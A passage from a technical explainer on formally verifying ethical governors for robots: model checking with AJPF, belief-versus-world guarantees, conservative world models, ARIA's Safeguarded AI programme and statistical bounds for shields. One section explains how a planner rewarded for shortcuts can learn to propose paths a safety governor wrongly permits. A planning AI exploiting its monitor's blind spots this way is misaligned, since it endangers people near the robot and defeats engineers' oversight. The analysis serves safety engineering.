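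Filtering can select a different action than adding all the scores would. If the only choices were to go on or to take the path across the hole, the totals would be 10 and 18, and a program that minimised the total would let the person fall. The engine compares the person's scores first, so it sends the robot across the hole. Winfield's original program used a weighted sum, but with weights large enough to have the same effect as a strict order.

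Within one class of actors, however, the engine adds scores together, so bumping into three people scores 12 and counts as worse than letting one person fall into the hole. Dennis and colleagues also note that the engine can't express that coming slightly too close to a person may be acceptable if it saves the robot from destruction, and that it rates an outcome the same way whatever the circumstances. It looks only one action ahead.

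### Checking the engine on every combination of outcomes

To check the engine by itself, Dennis and colleagues extended it to store the predicted outcomes and the selected actions as beliefs, so that properties could refer to them. They replaced the world model with a verification environment that offered four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. For each action, the environment randomly returned or omitted each of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. Each action could therefore have any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of outcomes, and AJPF explored all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions.

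It proved two main properties:

- If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ leaves the human in the hole, then it predicts the same for every other action.
- If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ leaves the robot in the hole, then every other action leaves the human in the hole, the robot in the hole or the human in a collision.

These results depend on the severities as well as the code. If someone had typed 14 instead of 4 for a collision, the engine would choose an action that drops the person into the hole (10) over one that bumps into them (14). The first property would fail, and AJPF would return such a choice as a counterexample. Dennis and Fisher describe this kind of check as confirming that a program implements its ranking.

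The human can still end up in the hole even though the first property is proved. In 8⁴ = 4,096 of the 65,536 combinations, all four actions lead to that outcome, and the engine selects one of them. An engine that never selected anything would satisfy both properties. This engine avoids that fault because the filter always keeps at least one action, but engineers should state "some action is always selected" as a separate property.

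### A grid that hid some of the cases

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine together with a simple world, a five-by-five grid of squares with a hole in the centre. A robot and two people started along one side. In each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the people never fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person, leaving the robot no safe straight path. Dennis and colleagues therefore added percepts to record when a person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that person. These let them prove that if the robot believes person 1 is in danger and believes it has a safe path to person 1, it never comes to believe that person 1 has fallen. They proved the same for person 2.

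Together, these two results are suspicious, because if both people walked towards the hole at once, the robot should sometimes have a path to both and time to save only one. Dennis and colleagues found that this never happened in their grid because the robot always made the same first move, to a far corner, and whenever both people were in danger afterwards, the hole blocked its path to person 2. A robot that chose at random among equally good squares could have behaved differently. The proof was correct but depended on an unintended detail of the set-up.

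They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, person 1 never falls into the hole, and person 2 falls with probability 0.71875. Winfield's 2014 trials had used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, with other e-pucks standing in for people. When there was only one "person", the robot saved it every time. With two, the results were very different from the model's.

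| Result with two people | Grid model | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|
| The robot saves at least one | always | about 58% of runs |
| The robot saves both | about 28% | 9% of runs |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, in which the robot can reach any square in a single step. In the trials, the real robot needed time to drive to a square and sometimes arrived too late. The people also behaved differently. They moved steadily towards the hole, and the result depended on small variations in when each one set off and in which direction.

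The selection programs also differed. The robots ran the Python program with its weighted sum, while AJPF checked the Java version with its filter. The proof therefore lacked AJPF's main advantage, which is that it checks the code that will run. The University of Liverpool's *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2014), the researchers' project note on this work, calls it preliminary and the scenario for the proof "very abstract".

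An engineer can look for hidden cases by asking why each property holds and by comparing the model's predictions with trials. If the model predicts a rescue in every run but the real robot achieves a rescue in 58 per cent of them, the model leaves out something important.

### From single actions to plans and tasks

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied how vehicles such as uncrewed aircraft choose a whole plan in an emergency. Their agent normally follows its ordinary plans. When something unforeseen happens, a planning or learning program proposes new ones, and the agent ranks them by a set of ethical principles whose order can depend on the situation. The researchers used AJPF to verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. An earlier version established that the agent never carries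 out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and otherwise takes the least unethical. However, the vehicle was hypothetical, and the researchers wrote the agent in a language made for the purpose.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, wanted to verify a governor that ran on a real robot. They concluded from the 2015 study that it is hard to extract an accurate model from Python code that is tightly integrated with a larger program. They therefore wrote BDIPython, a library for writing the selection program as a separate set of rules in Python. A translator automatically converts these rules into a form that AJPF can check. AJPF still checks a translation rather than the Python code itself, and for full assurance they recommend a model checker that works on Python directly.

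Their governor receives tasks from the robot's controller, such as "walk to object A", and simulates each one. If every task would let a person get too close to danger, the governor generates three more, in which the robot intercepts the person at different points. It then compares the tasks in pairs, using an order of priorities based on Asimov's laws of robotics, which the researchers chose because they are well known, not because they are a good code of ethics. The person's distance from danger comes first, then the robot's distance from an objective set by a human, and then the robot's own distance from danger. Walking distance or waiting time at the interception point breaks any tie.

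Distances can take infinitely many values, which would make the search endless. The verification environment therefore supplies only the result of each comparison. Each of the three distances in the order can favour task 1, task 2 or neither. Each of the two tie-breakers always favours one task, and the program may or may not have the belief that the person is close to danger. For two tasks, this makes 3³ × 2² × 2 = 216 combinations of inputs. AJPF checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws, taking 43 to 52 seconds for each, and found 1,192 states.

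### When the search becomes too large

With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week. Three tasks form three pairs to compare, which raises the number of combinations to (3³ × 2²)³ × 2, or about 2.5 million. Four tasks form six pairs and would allow about 3 trillion combinations. State explosion is easy to recognise because the model checker runs out of time or memory without producing a result. The greater danger is that engineers will leave something important out of the model so that the check can finish.

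Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the program eventually selects one of the three tasks, but AJPF quickly returned a counterexample. In it, the environment supplies contradictory comparisons, with task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then the best, so BDIPython selects none.

Real distances can't form such a circle. Bremner and colleagues therefore excluded these inputs, which also made the search smaller. AJPF could then prove, in about three days, that the program always selects a task. It also proved the three properties based on Asimov's laws, in 64 to 76 hours each, with 1,708,076 states. They support the new assumption with informal proofs in a supplement. The assumption is reasonable, but the guarantee now also depends on the software that makes the comparisons. If a bug causes that software to compare distances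 from two different moments, a circle can occur, and the robot receives no task.

The argument for checking only three tasks is that the governor generates three when it has to protect a person. In the rescue trials, though, the robot compared five: the three interception points and the two objects it could walk to. The check with three tasks does not directly cover that choice, so someone would have to show separately that the program treats five tasks as it treats three.

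The program stores its choice as a belief called "current_task", but the three published properties based on Asimov's laws refer to "current_plan". This may be only a typo in the paper. If the checked files had the same mismatch, the condition of each property would never hold, and AJPF would confirm all three whatever the program chose. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) have published the verification files under the paper's title, so readers can check which name they use.

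For the warehouse robot, the engineers can keep the search small by sorting outcomes into a few classes before passing them to the selection program. The consequence engine did this, and its four actions gave only 65,536 combinations to check, while comparing four tasks in pairs would give trillions.

### Code between the agent and the motors

Even a correct choice by the selection program has no effect if other code loses or overrides its command. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) tried to cover more of the path from choice to action for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot uses ROS, a software framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. An unverified navigation node plans the route and sends speed commands. The governor is a Gwendolen agent whose only rule is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle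 within 5 centimetres.

A laser scanner sends its measurements to a Java program, which gives the agent the belief "too close" if the shortest distance is below the limit. The agent's only plan then sends a stop signal and stores the belief "stopped". A Python node receives the stop signal and the navigation node's speed commands. It normally passes the commands to the motors, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.

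Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to prove

G(B(too close) → F B(stopped)).

The rule requires the robot to stop immediately, but AJPF has no operator for "in the next step", so the researchers proved only that the robot eventually stops. A robot that stops only after hitting the obstacle also satisfies that property. The proof also doesn't address whether 5 centimetres is enough distance to stop. Engineers who need exact timing can have the program count the stops still due, as the automaton for the three-cycle stop does, and store that number as a belief. They can then check that the robot never moves while a stop is due, which doesn't require a "next step" operator.

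A more serious weakness is that the agent's own plan stores the belief "stopped" right after sending the signal, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The belief should come from a sensor on the wheels. The published code for the verification environment also supplies only the belief "stopped", at random, and never "too close". If that is the only input, the property's condition is never met, and AJPF would have verified the property even for an agent without any plan. Trying to prove G ¬B(too close) would show whether this is so.

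Benjumea and colleagues modeled the Python node in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets stated conditions for every input. Dafny proved automatically that after a stop request the node answers every speed command with zero, and otherwise passes each command on unchanged. This extends the verification to part of the software between the agent and the motors.

The model simplifies the node in ways that limit what the proof shows. The model produces a speed of zero only when the next speed command arrives. If the navigation node crashes while the robot is moving, no further command comes, and the proof doesn't show that anything tells the motors to stop. Benjumea and colleagues explain that normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive, but in the model a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it. The proof therefore can't show that the real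 node waits long enough before it lets the robot move again.

The program that reads the laser measurements, the connection between Java and ROS, and the operating system remain unverified. The governor and the navigation software also share a scanner and a computer in this prototype, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate them in a final version.

Tests can reveal faults in this unverified code, but only in the situations tested. Benjumea and colleagues sent the robot to three inspection points and back, in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the laboratory they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In the simulation the governor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep routes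 away from walls. They also note that stopping doesn't always make the robot safe, because it may stop next to a hazard.

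## What the proof leaves to the predictions

Every property that AJPF proved about these governors concerns what a program believes, selects or sends. The people in the warehouse care about what happens in the aisle. Dennis and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. The property engineers would like to prove is

G ¬bad,

which means that nothing bad ever happens. The property they prove instead is

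G B(¬bad),

which Dennis and colleagues read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Properties with "eventually" change in the same way, from F good to F B(good).

The second formula is slightly stricter than that reading, because a program with no belief about the aisle violates it. Engineers should aim for the stricter version, as they did when they let the robot drive only if it believes the way is clear.

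Neither formula implies the other. A robot with a disconnected scanner and an outdated belief that the way is clear can satisfy G B(¬bad) while it runs somebody over. A robot that wrongly believes it is about to hit someone violates G B(¬bad) without harming anyone.

### Reasons for proving something about beliefs

Dennis and colleagues consider a complete proof about the world impossible because the world is continuous and unpredictable. A coarse model may be very inaccurate, and a detailed one soon becomes too complicated to analyse. A proof of G ¬bad would therefore depend on many simplifications inside an executable model, where users and sometimes even the modellers might miss them. A proof about beliefs keeps these assumptions separate, so engineers who learn more about the warehouse can revise an assumption without checking the program again.

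Dennis and colleagues also point out that the decision program often replaces a human pilot or operator, while engineers already trust the control system underneath. They therefore ask whether the program would decide as a person would, given the same sensor information. This is a sensible standard for judging a decision, but a reasonable decision based on wrong information can still injure a person in the aisle.

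The separation also lets engineers check one robot at a time. In an extended version of the search for a person in rubble, a searching robot tells a lifting robot where the person is. One property to check is that the searcher sends a message whenever it finds somebody, and another is that the lifter, if it receives the message, eventually believes the person is free. To conclude that every find leads to this belief, the engineers have to assume that every message arrives. If the lifter keeps clearing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, they can't prove that it will eventually believe the person is free even if it receives the message, because that report may never come. For this version, Dennis and colleagues proved only that if the lifter believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually intend to free them or believe they are free.

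Beliefs can also come in degrees. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies programs whose conditions refer to probabilities. In its example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and looks for coffee at position 2. Each attempt to move one unit succeeds with probability 0.5, and the robot can't observe whether it has moved. Its sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect. One property to check is whether the robot is almost certain to become convinced eventually that it has reached the coffee.

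A false alarm can make the robot certain that it has reached the coffee at position 2. The robot initially assigns equal probability to positions 0 and 1, so after one attempt to move, it considers position 2 possible. In fact, it can't be past position 1. It is at position 1 with probability 0.5, and the sensor there falsely reports coffee with probability 0.1. In 5 per cent of runs, the robot therefore becomes certain after its first reading that it is at position 2, and stops one unit short of the coffee.

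Liu and Lakemeyer's logic describes the actual world and the robot's model of it separately, so engineers can state and detect a mismatch between the two. The drawback is that the verification problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, but they identify a special case in which it is decidable.

### Six premises for safety in the aisle

The proof is about the program, so engineers need to add premises to conclude anything about the aisle. In the argument below, a move is safe in a given state if it causes no violation before the next decision and leaves the robot in W, the set of states in the real warehouse from which it can stay safe forever. W may differ from the set the engineers computed from their model. The robot starts in W.

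1. The selection program permits a move only if the world model predicts that the move is safe.
2. In every state that occurs in use, each move that the world model predicts to be safe really is safe.
3. The state from which the world model predicts is the robot's actual state, in every respect that affects the prediction.
4. The motors receive only moves that the selection program has just permitted, or the fallback.
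5. The robot carries out each command it receives, and does so on time.
6. Whenever the fallback begins, it is safe.

It follows that the robot never breaks the rule. At the start of a cycle, the robot is in W. The motors receive either a permitted move or the fallback (premise 4). If they receive a permitted move, the world model predicted that it was safe (premise 1) from the robot's actual state (premise 3), so it is safe (premise 2). The fallback is safe too (premise 6). The robot carries out the command (premise 5), so it causes no violation and is still in W when the next cycle begins. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

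The argument is valid, so a violation can occur only if a premise is false. In each of these examples, one premise is false and the other five can be true.

| Premise that fails | What happens in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| 1. Correct selection | A programmer reverses a comparison, so the program permits the moves with the worst predictions |
| 2. No false-safe predictions | The world model assumes that people walk, and a child runs out from behind a shelf |
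| 3. Correct sensing | Somebody stands on a ladder, and the scanner, mounted at shin height, reports a shelf |
| 4. No way round the governor | A technician's tablet sends speed commands straight to the motors |
| 5. Faithful execution | A worn relay delays a permitted "slow down" by half a second |
| 6. Safe fallback | On a loading ramp, the brakes can't hold a fully loaded robot, which rolls back into somebody |

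Model checking the selection program supports only premise 1. If each of the six premises had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift, the chance that at least one fails would be at most 6 in 1,000. A perfect proof of premise 1 would lower this bound to 5 in 1,000. Engineers can support premises 4 and 5 with further proofs and hardware tests, as Benjumea and colleagues did for part of the path to the motors. Premise 2 is harder to support because it concerns everything that might happen in the warehouse. It failed in the 2015 study, where the grid world predicted rescues that the real robot was too slow to make.

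### Inaccurate predictions that are good enough

Premise 2 rules out only one kind of error, the false-safe prediction. The proof still holds however many safe moves are misclassified as unsafe by the world model. A predictor that makes no false-safe predictions is called conservative, and it can be very inaccurate.

For example, the warehouse engineers could have the world model assume that everyone in view is about to run toward the robot at 3 metres a second. This is wrong about nearly everyone, but it never makes an unsafe move look safe if nobody in the warehouse runs faster than that. The next table compares this predictor with two others on 10,000 invented test moves, of which 100 are unsafe.

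| Predictor | Unsafe moves it calls safe | Safe moves it calls unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that everybody is about to run at the robot | 0 | 4,950 | 50.5% |
| Calls every move safe | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Calls every move unsafe | 0 | 9,900 | 1% |

The most accurate of the three makes the governor useless, because the governor then lets every unsafe move through. The least accurate satisfies premise 2, but it keeps the robot from ever leaving its parking place. Anyone judging a claim about a world model should therefore ask for the two error rates separately.

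*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes conservatism in its definition of a system with a safety guarantee. The system's world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the rule. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate these effects, allowing for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. The paper recommends this particularly for modelling people, since a model of human behaviour can hardly be both accurate and understandable. The model lists things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks the rule for each.

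Assuming that people move faster makes the robot stop more often, so it does less work. Against a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the governor had to refuse "go on" at gaps of 3.5 metres or less. For a person running at 3 metres a second, that distance grows to 5.25 metres, because the runner covers 3.75 metres in the 1.25 seconds the robot needs to stop. The engineers can recover some of that work by slowing the robot instead of changing the model. At half speed, the robot stops within 0.5 metres and 0.75 seconds, and the distance falls to 2.75 metres even for a runner.

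### How a 1 per cent error rate becomes 63 per cent

When a conservative predictor would make the robot too slow, engineers may settle for one that is rarely wrong. Suppose the planner considers many possible paths in each decision, and 100 of them are unsafe. The world model misjudges each unsafe path as safe with a probability of only 1 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that it misjudges at least one is

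1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The risk to people in the aisle depends on how the robot chooses among the permitted paths. If there are also 100 safe paths, all permitted, and the robot picks one at random, it takes an unsafe path in about 1 per cent of decisions. But a planner that learned to save time may rank the unsafe paths first, since cutting close behind somebody is quicker than waiting. The governor takes the first path on the list that passes, so the robot executes an unsafe path whenever the world model is wrong about at least one of them, which happens in 63 per cent of decisions. If the errors are also independent from one decision to the next, the chance of this happening within one second is 98 per cent.

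The planner ranks paths by speed, and the governor removes those it identifies as dangerous. Any dangerous paths left at the top of the list are therefore ones the world model got wrong. This doesn't require any intent by the planner to deceive the governor. Buyers at auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bid often comes from whoever overestimated the value most.

The risk grows with the number of unsafe candidates, from about 3 per cent with three to 99.3 per cent with 500. A governor that chooses among a few fixed moves is therefore less exposed than one that searches hundreds of paths. With 100 unsafe candidates, keeping the risk below 1 in 1,000 per decision requires a world model that misjudges no more than about 1 unsafe path in 100,000.

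The figure of 63 per cent assumes that errors are independent. If the world model misjudged either all 100 paths or none, the risk would be 1 per cent per decision. The risk in practice is probably between these two figures, since similar paths tend to share a mistake. But a planner that keeps learning while the governor is in place can increase the risk. It gets rewards for the shortcuts that pass and none for those that the governor blocks, so it may learn to propose the kind of path that the world model misjudges.

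A second world model can reduce the risk of permitting an unsafe path. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components that fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². If the governor permitted a path only when two independent models agreed it was safe, the error rate per path would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the risk per decision from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The reduction would be much smaller if both models were networks trained on the same recordings, because both would lack the same cases.

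Engineers should therefore measure errors on the paths that the planner proposes and the governor permits, where the error rate is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in a random sample of paths. If the safety argument relies on this measured rate, retraining the planner can undermine it, because the rate may not hold for the next version's proposals. A conservative predictor avoids this problem because it makes no false-safe predictions.

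### Why data alone cannot rule out a harmful action

The engineers might hope to establish premise 2 by collecting enough data. Suppose they have recorded many trials, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and that nobody has tried action a in state s. Let P be any model of the warehouse that fits the recordings. Let P′ be the same model, except that taking a in s always leads to a collision.

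The probability of the recordings under P is the product of the probabilities of the individual trials. The pair (s, a) doesn't occur in any trial, so changing P at that pair to get P′ doesn't change the product. P′ therefore fits the data as well as P does, however many trials of other pairs the engineers add. A predictor that labels action a safe in state s will be wrong if P′ is the true model. To avoid false-safe predictions in every environment that fits the data, it would have to label every untested action unsafe.

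That would exclude almost everything, because a scanner measures distances to the millimetre and the robot practically never meets exactly the same state twice. The engineers can group states, for instance by the square metre in which each person stands, but then they assume that the states in a group behave alike. An action that has gone well a hundred times may also still have a small chance of going wrong. The data can put an upper bound on that chance but can't show that it is zero.

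The argument is a version of David Hume's problem of induction. Engineers deal with it by making assumptions about the world, and four kinds are common.

Known physics excludes many of the harmful alternatives. A 200-kilogram robot can't jump sideways, so the engineers can discard every model in which it does. Physics is much less help in predicting which way a person will turn, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physical laws would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws alone.

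Smoothness means that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose a robot stops within 56 centimetres in a test at 1.5 metres per second. The engineers assume that the stopping distance grows by at most 1 centimetre for each extra centimetre per second of speed. They can then infer, without testing, that the robot stops within 66 centimetres at 1.6 metres per second. The assumption fails where conditions change abruptly, such as at the edge of an oil spill.

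A prior is the probability that the engineers assign to each possible model before they see the data. They may give P′ a very low prior because it treats one action as an exception for no reason. Bayesian inference then combines the prior with the data to give a probability that the action is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this approach for learned world models because many machine-learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations, whereas a distribution over many models can represent uncertainty. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, so they rely on approximations that improve with more computation. But the resulting probability is only as reliable as the prior, and the data can't correct a prior about actions that nobody has tried.

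Unchanging dynamics means that the warehouse will keep behaving as it did while the engineers were recording. The robot itself may change that behavior, because people who have learned that it always stops may begin to step in front of it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the same problem for cars, where a record of a million safe miles may stop being a good guide to future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around automated vehicles.

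The engineers should state which of these assumptions they use and where each could fail. Training the model on two million recorded moves is a reason to believe premise 2 only if something connects those moves to the ones the robot will make.

### Can anyone supply a good enough world model?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that deduction can establish properties of an algorithm, or of a program on an idealised machine, but not of a physical computer. A physical computer's behaviour is an empirical matter, so a proof about it can only be conditional on assumptions about the hardware. By this argument, even premise 1 is not fully proved for the warehouse robot, because AJPF's check of the program depends on the processor and underlying software working as described.

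The gap between a model of a processor and the processor itself is fairly small in practice, since chip makers test processors extensively and billions of them run the same instructions. The gap between a world model and a warehouse is much larger. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a developer of safety-critical AI should present a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They don't claim to prove that the world model matches the world. The guarantee holds relative to that model, so people can inspect the assumptions on which it depends. They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

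| Level | World model | Example for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions remain implicit in the training data | The planner without a governor |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models written by humans | A program that proposes models of how people walk, compared with published ones |
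| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | A model of walking speeds and turns that safety engineers have reviewed line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Braking equations derived from mechanics, with a proof that they never understate the distance |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The program never selects a move that it predicts to be unsafe" |

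AJPF's results belong in the last row of the table because they concern only the program and so hold in every possible world. A rule about collisions needs a model from one of the levels above. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to mix levels, with strong models of its own machinery and weaker ones of the people around it.

Critics doubt that anyone can produce such a model for the dangers that matter most. Nobody sells a car with a proof that it can't crash, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it might do in a human body, and proving that a chatbot's advice is harmless would require a model of everybody who might act on it. Even with perfect physical laws, one would need measurements of the starting conditions, and those measurements are always incomplete. On this view, formal methods produce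 estimates about the physical world, and calling them guarantees is misleading. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one approach among several, but he thinks that many papers claim far too much for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex, one of which is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably follows the rule in the model will follow it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but ε must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. Over the warehouse robot's 115,200 decisions in a shift, an ε of one in a million gives a probability of only 89 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, ε would have to be about 1 in 115 million.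 The bound on ε also has to hold for the steps that the planner chooses. In the example with 100 unsafe paths, an error rate of 1 per cent per path corresponds to an ε of 0.63.

Another reply is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This makes accurate prediction plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could obtain a model fit for a proof. The system's own model might be spread across billions of network weights in a form that nobody can audit. The system also needs to predict only that one plan will succeed, whereas a governor has to be right about every plan it permits.

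Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and an explicit world model at least lets people examine them. This seems right, and it answers anyone who would rather rely on tests alone. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, so the example supports modelling more than it supports proof.

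Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the application. A conservative model is realistic for the warehouse robot because it has few moves, known brakes and surroundings that its owner controls. If the engineers can't model children in the aisles, they can install a door to keep them out. Nobody has yet produced a comparable model for a system that advises millions of strangers or designs new molecules, and a developer who claims a guarantee for one should have to show the model first.

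### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to make such models and proofs practical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its supporters hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper", a kind of safety governor.

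ARIA changed that plan in late 2025, when it stopped the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he told *The Guardian* that complete guarantees of reliability might not come in time, and that controlling and limiting the harm was the most realistic course.

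Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million meant for machine learning went to software tools for modelling and proof. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA cancelled a planned second funding round for applications that control physical processes, although the projects from the first round continue. It instead invited cybersecurity proposals, due by 1 July 2026, from teams that build and verify critical components and from teams that attack them.

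ARIA justifies the move to cybersecurity by its urgency, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster there. The move also makes premise 2 easier to satisfy. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall, whose surroundings consist largely of incoming messages. A proof can cover every possible message without a model of who sends it, just as AJPF covered every combination of inputs. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs protected the software against intruders but did not establish that the helicopter would fly safely.

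The programme still intends to return to physical machines as its tools improve. One of Ammann's goals is to certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a single system. The theoretical work is meant to produce models that combine known probabilities with uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. Ammann expects that when AI systems can produce proofs in large numbers, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people audit them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

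## Bounding the error of a finite model learned from data

Suppose the warehouse engineers watched 100 people at the end of a shelf and 10 of them stepped into the aisle as the robot went on, so the engineers estimated the probability at 0.1. A true probability of 0.08 or 0.13 could easily have produced the same count, so a governor that treats 0.1 as exact may permit moves that break its rule. If the world model has finitely many states, the engineers can calculate a range for each probability and state how confident they are that all the ranges contain the true values. They can then build a shield that keeps the rule for every combination of values within the ranges.

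### From counts to ranges

The Clopper-Pearson interval is a common choice for bounding a transition probability. Suppose the engineers tried action a in state s N times, and k of the trials led to state s′. The upper end of the interval is the largest probability at which the chance of k or fewer such transitions is at least τ/2, where τ is the error rate the engineers accept. The lower end is the smallest probability at which the chance of k or more is at least τ/2. The interval misses the true probability in at most a fraction τ of data sets collected this way, whatever that probability is.

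With τ = 0.05, a count of 10 people out of 100 gives a range from 0.049 to 0.176. A count of 100 out of 1,000 gives 0.082 to 0.120, and 1,000 out of 10,000 gives 0.094 to 0.106. Making the range ten times narrower takes roughly a hundred times as much data.

A shield relies on all of its ranges at once. If there are ψ ranges, each with an error rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one excludes the true value is at most ψτ. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to build shields for environments with unknown transition probabilities. One test environment is a grid of 225 cells with five actions, which has at most 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 transitions. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each range may have an error rate of only about 2 in 10 million.

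The ranges turn the MDP into a robust MDP, which replaces the single distribution P(s, a) with the set 𝒫(s, a) of all distributions whose probabilities lie within the ranges. If every range contains the true probability, the true MDP is one of those the robust MDP allows. A guarantee obtained this way is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the width of the ranges.

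Data alone cannot show that an unobserved event is impossible. If none of the 100 people ran at the robot, the range for the probability of that event still extends from 0 to 0.036. No amount of data brings the upper end to zero, so without further assumptions any state might follow any other, and a collision might follow from standing still. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe two remedies. Engineers may know from the structure of the environment which transitions are possible. Otherwise, they can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the lower ends of the ranges for the observed next states then add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, any other next state would have a probability below the minimum and can be ruled out.

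The second remedy is risky in the warehouse because the engineers assume that anything that can happen in a state has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 per visit. A child who runs out from behind a shelf once in 100,000 visits violates this assumption, and such rare events are a main reason for having a governor.

### How many trials a claim of safety takes

Suppose the engineers want to show that a certain move in a certain state causes a collision with a probability below 0.1 per cent. They run N trials and observe no collision. If the true probability were 0.1 per cent or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999ᴺ. It falls below 1 per cent when

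N > ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9,

so 4,603 trials without a collision support the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

The shield needs such a claim for every state-action pair. To be 99 per cent confident about 1,000 pairs at once, the engineers can allow each claim an error rate of only 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This raises the number of trials to about 11,500 per pair, or 11.5 million in all.

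| Harm probability to rule out | Pairs covered at once | Trials per pair | Trials in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 4,603 | 4,603 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11,508 | 11.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 18,412 | 18.4 billion |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 115,124 | 115 million |

Covering more pairs adds little to the trials needed for each pair, because that number grows only logarithmically as the allowed error rate shrinks. But showing that the probability of harm is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Keeping the risk of a collision below 1 in 1,000 per shift required a risk below 1 in 100 million per decision. Showing this for a single pair would take about 460 million trials.

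About 100 eight-hour shifts may not be enough, even though the robot makes 11.5 million decisions in that time. Some pairs come up constantly and others almost never, and the rarest pair needs as many trials as each of the others. The trials also have to be independent. The robot makes 4,603 decisions in 19 minutes, but it might meet only a dozen people in that time, and forty decisions about the same person don't count as forty independent trials.

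The engineers also have to fix the number of trials in advance. If a collision occurs in trial 3,000 and they restart the count without changing anything, a dangerous move gets another chance to pass by luck, and with enough restarts it eventually will. To tolerate one collision, they should plan for it from the beginning, which takes about 6,640 trials instead of 4,603.

### Why single estimates let dangerous moves through

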